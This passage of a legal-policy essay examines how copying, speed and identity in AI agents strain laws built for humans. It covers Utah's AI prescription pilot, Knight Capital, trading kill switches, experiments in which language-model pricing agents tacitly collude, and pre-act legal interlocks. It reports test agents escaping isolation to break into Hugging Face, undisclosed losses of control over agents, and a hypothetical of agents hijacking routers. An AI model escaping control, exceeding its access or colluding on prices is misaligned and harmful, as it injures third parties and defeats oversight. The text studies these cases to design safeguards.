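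Suspending a permit is the bluntest remedy because it stops every copy. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars. Taking away a human driver's licence after such a crash would have removed only that driver, but suspending the whole fleet was justified because every car had the same software and could have reacted the same way.

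Britain has gone further in replacing the driver in law. According to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the manufacturer or software developer responsible for how a car drives while it is driving itself, and the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable. Under a 2018 Act, insurers compensate victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act still depends on detailed regulations, and in June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

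Interface proposes a similar shift for AI agents, in which liability moves from users to developers as users lose control. Copying is a separate reason for the shift, because even a user with good control over one instance can correct only that instance, while the developer can correct all of them.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

The law normally leaves prescriptions to licensed professionals. Utah waived its requirements for Doctronic's AI system, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It checks the patient's identity and prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It is not allowed to start or change a treatment or to renew controlled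 substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

Utah's licensing division agreed to take no action over the AI's prescription renewals, or against a doctor who is merely the named prescriber, as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Patients can still sue, but Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether Doctronic will have the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has.

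Review by doctors decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every renewal after it goes. After that, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum result for moving to the next phase.

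In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board called for the pilot's suspension. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or may notice that the drug has stopped working (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State officials refused, explaining that doctors were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The officials have since set up a joint working group with the board.

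The early results are good. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these agreed 91% of the time. In 97% of these cases, either the first or a second doctor found renewal appropriate. Where the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it too cautious in 31% of cases. According to slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The doctors worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent evaluation.

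This is evidence that the AI's average decision is about as good as a doctor's, but much weaker evidence about rare errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with 1 patient in 1,000, a review of 250 patients would find no mistakes of this kind 78% of the time, and a review of all 1,250 would find none 29% of the time. The agreement also covers so many drugs that 250 patients would average little more than one per drug if each renewed one. Since most requests will be for common drugs, some of the others may not come up before the review becomes less strict. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter threshold of 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the threshold in the signed agreement is 250 patients.

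A newly qualified doctor may also have gaps in knowledge that no exam has found. But those gaps affect only that doctor's patients, while a gap in Doctronic's system could affect every patient in the state who takes the drug. The same thresholds would be generous for one doctor but may be too low for a system with no limit on its number of patients.

Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, so the AI was not yet renewing anything by itself. Utah has expanded the experiment anyway. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four companies with pilots in October 2026, including Doctronic. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots extend to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Several systems are better than one if their errors differ. If the companies build on the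 same underlying model, patients may benefit less than the number of companies suggests.

### What one licence covers

A licence for an AI system has to state how many copies it covers and what happens if the system changes overnight, questions that a doctor's licence does not have to address. After the early results, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may well improve the system, but the doctors' reviews would then concern an earlier version. The agreement provides for regular updates and does not restart the patient count after an update, although the state may add safeguards or end the agreement at any time.

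For the long term, Utah is considering, among other models, a licence like a doctor's, which a system would get after a state-monitored "digital residency". A doctor who completes a supervised residency is the same person who then treats patients. With software, this is true only if the licence identifies the version that passed, including its instructions and drug database, because changing either could affect decisions as much as changing the model would. Another of Utah's ideas, overseeing the system throughout its life and checking for "model drift", fits software better.

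UNCITRAL's law on transferable records allows some changes to a record, but requires a reliable way to identify the record and to separate authorised changes from others. A licence could similarly identify the approved version, let the company correct spelling in the patient messages without permission, and require a new review for any change that could affect which prescriptions the system renews. When a new version replaces an old one for safety reasons, the old version should stop working, just as a paper bill ceases to have effect when an electronic one replaces it.

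A full review by doctors after each update would be expensive and could delay urgent repairs. One advantage of software over people is that the company can run the new version on the earlier patients' cases, without sending anything to a pharmacy, and ask doctors to review only the decisions that changed. This will not reveal errors on drugs that none of those patients took, so the new version should also start with a small share of new requests. If it handles 100 of 10,000 renewals a day, a flaw that affects every decision will reach at most 100 patients on the first day.

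The licence should also limit the number of patients in proportion to the evidence. For example, the state could allow 2,500 patients after a successful review of 250, then raise the limit as more reviews come in.

### Software and franchises

Copying predates AI, and one could object that the law already handles it. A faulty spreadsheet formula gives the same wrong answer to everyone who uses it. A restaurant franchise copies its recipes to hundreds of kitchens, so one dangerous instruction could make people ill at all of them.

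The objection is right that copying alone does not justify a new body of law, because product law has long treated a design as a common cause of many accidents. Aviation regulators approve aircraft designs as well as licensing pilots. In 2019 they grounded all Boeing 737 MAX aircraft worldwide after the same flight-control software contributed to two crashes.

But in most of these examples, people can still catch a copied error before it causes harm. A cook can notice that the chicken is still raw after the 10 minutes the manual allows, and cooks in different kitchens will not all miss it. An accountant may see that a spreadsheet total is absurd. An AI agent that replaces their judgement removes this protection. It also takes on jobs that the law regulates mainly through individual licences and individual fault, which is where functional equivalence is most misleading. A lawmaker who looks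 for the AI's human counterpart will choose the pilot, but the design of the aircraft is at least as good a comparison for a copied system. Doctronic's system needs elements of the rules for both pilots and aircraft designs, because it makes decisions about individual patients but has a single design.

### One repair for every copy

Correlated errors are also easier to correct. If 10,000 doctors misunderstand an interaction between two drugs, a health authority has to send a warning and hope that they read and remember it, whereas a developer can correct the same misunderstanding in 10,000 instances of one system with one update. The update also reaches instances that have not yet encountered a patient taking both drugs, so correcting the error after an injury in one town can prevent injuries in others. Deterrence matters less when a regulator can require the developer to fix the error.

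Someone has to find the error first, and repetition helps with that too. In the third phase of Utah's pilot, a random 5% sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one case of a flaw that affected 40 patients in a month, but only a 23% chance if the flaw affected 5. A doctor's isolated lapse would be just as hard to find, and finding it would do little to help other doctors' patients. Some patients will have received the wrong drug by the time the sample reveals the flaw, so sampling suits mild and reversible errors better than fatal ones.

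An update can also spread a new error as quickly as it corrects an old one, which is another reason to start with a small share of users. Waymo and Doctronic run their own systems, so they can correct every copy, but a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot force people to install a correction. Regulators could make a licence conditional on the deployer being able to update or stop every instance it runs. This would resemble the control requirement for electronic bills of lading, although its purpose would be to ensure that somebody can withdraw copies rather than to prevent copying.

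## Speed: rules that assume time to notice and correct

The power to stop every copy of a faulty system helps only if somebody finds the fault and uses that power in time. Managers check their staff's work at the end of the day or the week. Customers complain when a wrong bill arrives, and courts award compensation months or years later. These safeguards keep losses small only if harm builds up slowly. The right to withdraw a mistyped order also assumes that the buyer will soon notice the mistake.

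Suppose an online clothing shop has 12,000 returned items to refund after a sale. Each customer paid 60 euros for an item with a list price of 100, but the refund instructions mistakenly use the list price, so every refund is 40 euros too high. After four hours, the finance department checks the day's payments and stops the refunds. By then, a clerk who spends five minutes on each refund has approved 48, while an AI agent that approves 50 a minute has approved all 12,000.

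The loss in such cases is:

loss = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes until stopped

The loss is 0.2 × 40 × 240 = 1,920 euros for Nadia and 50 × 40 × 240 = 480,000 euros for the agent. The instructions, the error and the pile of returns are the same in both cases. Nadia would also lose the shop 480,000 euros if nobody stopped her, but only after 1,000 working hours, or about six months. To limit the agent's loss to 1,920 euros, the finance department would have to stop it within 58 seconds.

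The formula leaves out any money the shop recovers and holds the rate and the loss per action constant. It also treats the time until someone notices as fixed, although a large loss is easier to spot than a small one. But it separates the rate, the loss per action and the time until someone notices, and a rule could limit any of the three. Human supervision mainly affects the time until someone notices, and there is a limit to how fast people can react.

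### Knight Capital

Securities markets faced this problem long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, was trying to fill 212 small customer orders. According to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, Knight's automated router sent more than 4 million orders into the market in the first 45 minutes of trading. Knight was left with about 3.5 billion dollars' worth of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about 3.15 billion dollars' worth of shares it did not own in 74 others. It eventually lost more than 460 million dollars.

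According to the order, over 4 million trades were completed. That is about 89,000 a minute, at an average loss of roughly 115 dollars each. A human trader who lost 115 dollars on a trade would have attracted little attention.

International Business Times' *Knight Capital Fined for $460m NYSE Trading Glitch* traces the fault to 2005, when Knight moved a section of code in the router and broke a function that the firm no longer meant to use but never removed. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some orders then triggered the broken function. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

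Investment Executive reports that Knight's systems sent automated emails about the problem before the market opened, and that nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the router kept sending orders while technicians looked for the cause. Knight had a tool that monitored its financial risk but had not connected it to the router, so exceeding the firm's own limits did not stop the orders (Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*).

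A bigger threat of liability probably would not have helped. The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and the fine added less than 3% to those losses. Knight already had strong financial reasons to avoid such an error, but it lacked a way to stop the error within a minute or two.

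### Limits that apply before a trade

The SEC had already adopted its market access rule in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to control the risks of that access, including risks to other traders and to the financial system, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes the required controls, which cover erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. The rule did not prevent Knight's failure, the best-known of the kind it covers, because the SEC discovered that Knight's controls were inadequate only after they had failed.

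The limit on total capital matters more here than any check on single orders. Most of Knight's orders probably looked ordinary individually, so a program that checked each one separately might have let them all through. A running total would have shown within seconds that the router had traded far more shares than the 212 customers had asked for.

The European Union went further in MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, which has applied since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must test the algorithm before using it and set limits on the price, size and number of its orders. It must have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Exchanges must be able to tell which orders came from an algorithm, which algorithm produced each one, and who started that algorithm. These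 rules are agent-specific because they apply only where a computer decides the details of an order with little or no human involvement. The American rule covers every order that passes through the broker, including those a person typed.

Nobody can count the disasters these rules have prevented, because an order that a broker's own system blocks rarely becomes public. One exception occurred in May 2022 in London, where regulators had kept the EU's rules after Brexit. A Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares in portions over the day, and the trader cancelled the order after it had sold $1.4 billion.

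The fixed limits blocked most of the order, although Citigroup had no limit that would have rejected all of it. The algorithm's slow pace gave the trader time to correct the rest. The warnings helped much less, because the trader could dismiss a pop-up without scrolling through all the alerts. A human made the mistake, which is a good reason to apply at least the size limits to human and AI agents alike.

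The clothing shop could copy the limit on totals. It expects to refund 60 euros per item, or 3,000 euros a minute. If the payment system pauses when refunds within one minute reach 3,600 euros, it will pause after 36 refunds of 100 euros each. By then the shop will have overpaid by 1,440 euros, less than it would have lost with Nadia. The limit would also cause false alarms, since a batch of expensive coats could trigger the pause. An overpayment of 5 euros per refund would keep the total below the limit and continue until somebody noticed it in the accounts.

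### When every system works as intended

Speed can also cause harm without any malfunction. Competition law forbids sellers from agreeing on prices, but lets each seller watch its rivals' prices and respond. A court could hardly order a shop to ignore what its competitors charge. Allowing this does little harm as long as sellers find it hard to keep prices high without an agreement.

Suppose 20 online shops sell the same coffee machine, which costs each of them 100 euros. Customers buy 2,000 a year and always choose the cheapest shop. If all the shops charge 130 euros, their combined profit is 60,000 euros a year, or 3,000 each. A shop that charges one cent less takes all the sales until the others react. After that, all the shops sell at cost.

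If shops can change their prices only once a year, the shop that undercuts gains about 57,000 euros in that year and loses 3,000 euros in every later year. At 10% interest, those later losses are worth 30,000 euros today, so undercutting is profitable and the high price does not last. If shops can change their prices daily, the same shop gains about 156 euros before its rivals respond and loses future profits worth about 31,500 euros. All 20 shops are therefore better off keeping their price at 130, even if they have never spoken to each other.

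Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derived the general condition. Let *n* be the number of sellers, *π* their total profit per period at the high price, and *d* the discount factor, which is the value today of one euro of profit in the next period. A seller that keeps to the high price earns *π*/*n* in every period, worth (*π*/*n*)/(1 − *d*) today. A seller that undercuts earns *π* once and then nothing. The high price therefore holds if:

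(*π*/*n*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *π*, or *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

With 20 sellers, the discount factor must be at least 0.95. At 10% annual interest, it is about 0.909 for a one-year period, which is too low, and 0.9997 for a one-day period, which is high enough.

| Time between price changes | Discount factor | Most sellers for which the high price holds |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.909 | 11 |
| Six months | 0.953 | 21 |
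| One month | 0.992 | 126 |
| One day | 0.9997 | about 3,800 |

Economists would not expect 3,800 shops to keep up a high price in practice. The calculation assumes identical products and costs, steady demand, no new sellers, and rivals who see every price cut and respond by selling at cost forever. Ivaldi and colleagues show that relaxing these assumptions generally makes high prices harder to maintain. For example, if a new competitor might enter at any time, existing sellers have less future profit to protect.

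By this arithmetic, human shopkeepers who change prices every month could already keep the price at 130, so changing prices faster only makes it easier to meet a condition they already meet. The harder task for 20 shopkeepers is to settle on the same price without talking, notice when one of the other 19 cuts it, and trust the rest to respond. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not predict which of the possible outcomes a market will reach. An AI agent can check the other 19 prices every few minutes, which removes the difficulty of noticing a cut. Finding out whether agents also settle on high prices by themselves requires experiments.

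### Experiments with pricing agents

*Institutional AI* (2026) cites evidence that programs that automatically adjust prices are already widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so much of the competition there is between programs. Earlier experiments found that simple learning algorithms could arrive at high prices without communicating, but only after long and costly training.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices in a simulated market and told each, in everyday language, to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or price wars, or reveal that the rival was a computer. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. An updated version of the paper from August 2026 reports the same result with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

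Small changes in the instructions affected prices. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, prices rose further, and profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. When they mentioned selling more by lowering the price, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about avoiding price wars was at least part of the cause.

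A capable human manager might reason in the same way. Fish and colleagues cite a survey in which managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills favoured undercutting. If 20 shops replace 20 managers of mixed ability with equally cautious agents, the market loses the impatient managers who used to start price wars.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much collusion depends on the agents being alike. Two patient agents pushed prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. A larger model paired with a smaller one still kept prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

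More competitors also helped, but not at first. The increase was 36% with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Five is far fewer than the 3,800 sellers in the table, and the drop suggests that agreeing on a price without talking remains difficult for agents too. But the tests used one set of models over a limited number of rounds, so they don't establish that five sellers will always be enough. Keppo and colleagues mention similar evidence from real markets, a study of petrol stations in which pricing software increased margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

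How a company sets up its agent may matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two setups in an experiment with identical goods, as in the coffee machine example. Agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 periods moved towards competitive prices when they played against each other. The effect of speed can't be isolated, because the agents also differed in what they saw and in whether they chose a single price or a range of prices with probabilities.

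### State laws on pricing software

A manager and an AI agent that both watch rivals and match their prices are doing the same thing, so a court that treated them as equivalent would allow both. Recent American laws mostly do not change that result and concentrate on competitors that share software.

Since January 2026, California has prohibited the use of a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes this as a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The state also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. An analysis for the California Legislature had warned that software can punish a company in real time, without human intervention, for departing from a coordinated price, and that federal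 courts often dismissed such cases early. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* reports that California therefore also lowered the standard for what a complaint must contain.

Other states limited their laws to the rental market. New York's law covers rent-setting tools (Baker McKenzie, *State antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing*, 2025). Connecticut has banned landlords from using software that recommends rents using competitors' non-public data, and a New Jersey law against some forms of parallel rent-setting takes effect in July 2027.

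None of this would clearly apply to the 20 coffee machine shops if each used its own agent to set prices based on publicly visible prices. Even if they all used the same model and a court considered it a common pricing algorithm, California's ban would still require an agreement or coercion. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, has warned companies that "'the model did it' is not compliance". That warning is fair when a company cannot explain its prices, but independent pricing is still not an agreement.

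Slowing the agents down would not be practical either. New Jersey's 2027 rules on personalised grocery prices allow certain price differences based on cost, but only if the price changes no more than once in 24 hours. These rules target personalised pricing, not collusion, and the table shows that daily changes are more than fast enough to support a high price. To prevent this, the state would have to freeze prices for more than six months at a time with 20 sellers, and for more than seven years with two. No shop could survive a seven-year freeze if its costs rose.

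Large buyers can sometimes achieve the same effect at lower cost. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government bought vaccines in bulk, so that suppliers had more to gain from winning each auction and longer to wait for the next. For ordinary shops, preserving differences between sellers seems more promising, for instance by examining shared data and pricing software when two companies want to merge. Keppo and colleagues found that agents respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Regulators could ask for such instructions, but they would have to test the resulting prices, because Fish and colleagues found that harmless-looking wording can push prices up.

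### Checking authority before each act

Trading firms check orders against limits before sending them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending such checks to every act with legal consequences that an AI agent takes. It argues that the law influences people through a loop in which a person knows the rules, acts, suffers or observes the consequences, and behaves differently next time. A penalty after the event has not been shown to change what an AI agent does next, and the agent acts too fast for the person who pays the penalty to supervise each act.

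This is only partly convincing. A company that has paid for its agent's mistake can change the agent, and the change may reach every copy. But by then the agent may have repeated the mistake thousands of times.

In their design, the people responsible for an agent decide in advance what it may do and record this in a legal document. Parts of the document are ordinary text, and parts are code. The clothing shop might write that the agent must refund customers fairly, and add code under which no refund may exceed the amount in the payment record, refunds may not exceed 3,600 euros a minute, and anything above 500 euros goes to a manager. Before each refund, a separate program called the "legal interlock" applies these clauses and gives one of four answers:

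- *allow* the refund;
- *deny* it;
- *escalate* it to a responsible person;
- *forward* it to the system that holds the current records, if the local copy is not enough to decide.

Ordinary access controls determine only which systems the agent can reach, such as the shop's bank. Once it has access, they may treat a refund of 100 euros the same as one of 60. The interlock checks whether the shop authorised the particular payment. It also sits outside the model, so the limit holds even if the agent decides to ignore it.

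When two companies' agents deal with each other, each side's interlock applies the contract between the companies. The contract can require both interlocks to return "allow" before an important act proceeds. For all other acts, the system detects a disagreement between the interlocks only afterwards, which brings back the problem the design was meant to solve.

The first clause would have prevented the clothing shop's error completely, but only if somebody had thought to write it. The person who copied the wrong price into the refund instructions might also have copied it into the clause. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that whatever the clauses omit remains uncontrolled, and that bad drafting can do more harm than good. Vague standards are even harder to enforce, because code can enforce a maximum price but cannot determine whether an advertisement is misleading. The document can name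 a person or another AI model to evaluate that, though the model may also make mistakes.

Escalation also uses up human attention. The shop's agent handles 3,000 refunds an hour. If 1% of them go to a manager who needs two minutes for each, they take up all of the manager's time. At 5%, the manager would have 24 seconds for each refund and would probably begin to approve them without reading, much as the Citigroup trader dismissed the alerts. Blycha and colleagues would limit the rate of escalations and record who approved what. If there were still too many, they would narrow the agent's powers or bring in a second approver. They also expect a program to learn from the manager's past decisions, but it could only make the rules stricter. They accept that they cannot ensure the manager thinks about the remaining cases.

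The evidence so far is thin. Blycha and colleagues cite a test in which a similar layer of fixed rules improved the answers of all four leading models tested, across about 12,600 responses. But that system gave advice to the public and did not act on anyone's behalf, and its developers excluded AI agents from their recommendations. A simulation of the full design is under way, but its results, including how long each check takes, have not yet appeared. Even if the simulation succeeds, the design would not cover companies that refuse to join, and members could only turn away those companies' agents.

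### The cost of waiting

Companies use AI agents largely because they are fast, so a rule that makes an agent wait could remove much of its value. If a manager had to approve each of the 12,000 refunds, at two minutes each, the job would take 400 hours. That is still less than Nadia's 1,000 hours, but the work left for a person would be the more tedious part of her job.

This is a strong argument against requiring human approval of every act, but a much weaker one against automatic limits, which need to pause the agent only when something looks wrong. The limit of 3,600 euros a minute does not delay any refunds as long as totals are normal.

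The effect of a decision can often also be delayed without delaying the decision itself. Suppose the agent approves a refund at once, but the bank sends the money four hours later. The finance department's usual check would then find the error before any money left, and the loss would fall from 480,000 euros to nothing. Few customers would notice, since card refunds commonly take days. If complaints about the wait cost the shop 10 cents per refund, or 1,200 euros in total, the delay would be worth it as long as the chance of such an error were above 1 in 400.

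Other jobs cannot wait four hours. An agent that blocks payments from stolen cards is useless if it acts after the thief has spent the money. But a bank can unblock a card within minutes if the agent was wrong, so it makes sense to let the agent act before anyone checks its decision. The same agent should need more permission to close a customer's account, which is harder to undo and rarely as urgent.

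The difficult cases are acts that are both urgent and irreversible, such as share trades. Exchanges and brokers have shown that automatic checks can work even when trading is very fast. But a firm that checks its orders voluntarily may lose trades to one that doesn't, which is a reason to require the same checks of every firm in a market.

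## Identity: deciding which AI agent acted

A rule requiring every firm to check its AI agents' orders is hard to enforce unless someone can tell which firm each agent belongs to. Courts and regulators seldom have this problem with employees, because each employee has one body and usually one legal name. An AI agent has no body, and the company that runs it can update, copy or delete it in seconds.

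### What a person's identity does

Suppose Petra, a freelance bookkeeper, steals 4,000 euros from a dental practice by paying a supplier she invented. The practice knows her name and address, so it can sue her and collect the debt from her savings. If a criminal court convicts her, the conviction goes on her record. A professional body may ban her from the work, and other dentists will hear about her. Petra knew beforehand that these consequences would fall on her and not on somebody else, and that knowledge keeps many bookkeepers honest.

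All of this depends on Petra having a stable identity, which her body provides without help from the law. That identity gives victims a particular person to claim against. It lets people recognise a wrongdoer who comes back, which makes reputations, criminal records and bans possible. It also makes the consequences fall on whoever made the decision, which is necessary for deterrence. An AI agent needs a substitute for each of these functions, and one substitute may not serve them all.

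### What stays the same in an AI agent

Suppose the dental practice uses an AI agent from a software vendor to pay its bills, and the agent pays 4,000 euros to a fraudster who sent a false invoice. The dentist wants to stop using "that agent". But the agent consists of a model, a running instance, stored notes from earlier sessions, the vendor's instructions, and tools such as access to the practice's bank account.

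| Part of the agent | After the vendor installs a new model | After the vendor copies the agent | Effect of banning this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Different | Same | Also stops other customers' agents |
| Instance | New | A second one starts | None, because the session is over |
| Memory | Usually the same | Same at first, then the copies diverge | Vendor can erase the notes or move them |
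| Instructions | Usually the same | Same | Vendor can reword them in minutes |
| Tools and access | Same | Same only if the copy gets the credentials | Stops the payments, whichever agent makes them |

The model is too broad a target. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that nearly all of them rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Knowing which family the payment agent uses identifies it about as well as knowing which of three large universities Petra attended would identify her. The instance is too narrow a target because it no longer exists by the time anyone complains.

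After an update, the dentist sees the same product name and notes, but the model that misjudged the invoice is new. As with Doctronic's updates, the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one. If the agent is copied, both agents have the same past, and nothing in either determines which one should be blamed.

Controlling access is more useful. The practice can withdraw any agent's access to its bank account, whatever the agent consists of. This doesn't identify the agent, but it reduces the need to.

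### When one firm runs every instance

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's complaint alleges that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nobody has had to decide whether these were 700 actors or one, because OpenAI was running the test and is the company to pursue either way. A coalition of 15 states could send its demands directly to OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows.

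California sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November 2026 for unfair business practices and public nuisance. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public and of testing models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. These claims concern the company's own conduct, so the state need not prove what any single agent was trying to do. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

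Even in this easy case, tracing the intrusion to OpenAI took time. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face could see the attack, but much of the evidence about its source was in OpenAI's records. An operator that wanted to stay hidden could have said nothing. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

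How a court counts violations may still affect the penalty. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Against both defendants, the total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $3.5 million if it counted 700 attacking agents. It might count something else, such as misleading statements. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders that California wants would probably matter more than either sum.

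### The home-network story

*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, opens with a much harder case, set in 2030. A Claude app offers to speed up a family's slow internet connection, and a user accepts. The Claude agent starts 17 copies of itself. Some of them consult a service based on GPT-7, while small, cheap Qwen agents examine the router and nearby access points. Amazon's Alexa, which runs the family's home devices, coordinates with them and soon announces that the connection can be made 60% faster.

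Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. Some AI system found routers with weak security and logged in with their factory passwords, which can be a serious crime in the United States.

The user asks Claude to investigate. Claude finds that the Qwen agents consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced network-mapping service, and that an AI calling itself a Claude agent approved one of the routes. Nobody admits to running that agent. MeshBoost's operators insist that their AIs only pass on users' data, and the Qwen agents no longer exist. The 18 known Claudes might count as one agent, because they started as identical copies, or as 18, because they have separate tasks.

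### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib separate two problems in this story. The first is establishing *thin identity*, a reliable link from an AI agent's action to a responsible human or organisation. The user may have been careless, MeshBoost may have given the agents false assurances, or a stranger may have set up the Qwen agents to take over people's routers. A court cannot consider whether anyone was at fault until someone finds out who was running the unclaimed Claude. Banks have to solve a similar problem under "know your customer" rules, which tie each account to an identifiable person. The problem is harder with AI agents because everyone who uses them risks liability and so has some reason to make their actions difficult to trace.

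*Thick identity* distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting actors on which the law can impose duties and sanctions. The case for it is partly that liability does not deter a principal who had no practicable way to prevent the harm. A Walmart employee who commits murder, by contrast, could have chosen not to. AI agents also make many decisions that no human reviews. They already change their plans when a tool fails or a method becomes too expensive, so Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect them to respond to legal penalties too. This requires the agents to behave as if they had goals, but not to be conscious.

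But a penalty has to reach the right agent. Suppose Anna gets the blame for everything her identical twin, Betty, does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. The law would have to treat the twins as two actors in the first case and as one in the second. It would likewise have to draw the boundaries between AI agents according to their goals. Nobody can reliably read those goals from a model's weights, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

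### The algorithmic corporation

The proposed solution to both problems is a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. The law would treat all the AI systems working for it as one actor.

Cryptographic keys would replace directors and officers. The owner would give a main key to an AI manager, which would issue tokens with narrower powers to other instances. In the home network, one instance's token might let it look at the router's settings but not change them, and another's might let it spend up to 100 dollars. A bank or shop would check the token against a public register in a fraction of a second, much as browsers check the identity of websites. The bank or shop would not need to know whether today's instance is the same as yesterday's.

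Any act with a valid token would count as the A-corp's own. Unlike an employer, an A-corp could not argue that its agent had acted outside the job. Investigators could trace a token back to the main key and the human owner, which provides thin identity. Owners would normally lose only what they had invested, although courts could reach their other assets in cases such as fraud or inadequate capital. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for significant actions in public, and should require businesses to check the agents' credentials.

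Signatures suit contracts because a seller can refuse to deal with an agent that has none. They help much less when an agent harms someone who never agreed to deal with it. Under the rule in *How to Count AIs*, an act legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries that A-corp's certificate. But an agent needs no certificate to log in to a router that still has its factory password, so the one that entered the contractor's network need not have shown one. Read literally, the rule would then attribute the break-in to nobody. The law would also have to make A-corps responsible for unsigned acts by the agents they run, and proving who ran an agent would again require the records missing from the story.

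### Would control of resources make AI agents coherent?

Thick identity is supposed to follow from the A-corp's property. An AI agent needs resources to achieve any goal, above all the computing power it runs on. If A-corps hold those resources, an AI manager has a strong reason to guard the main key.

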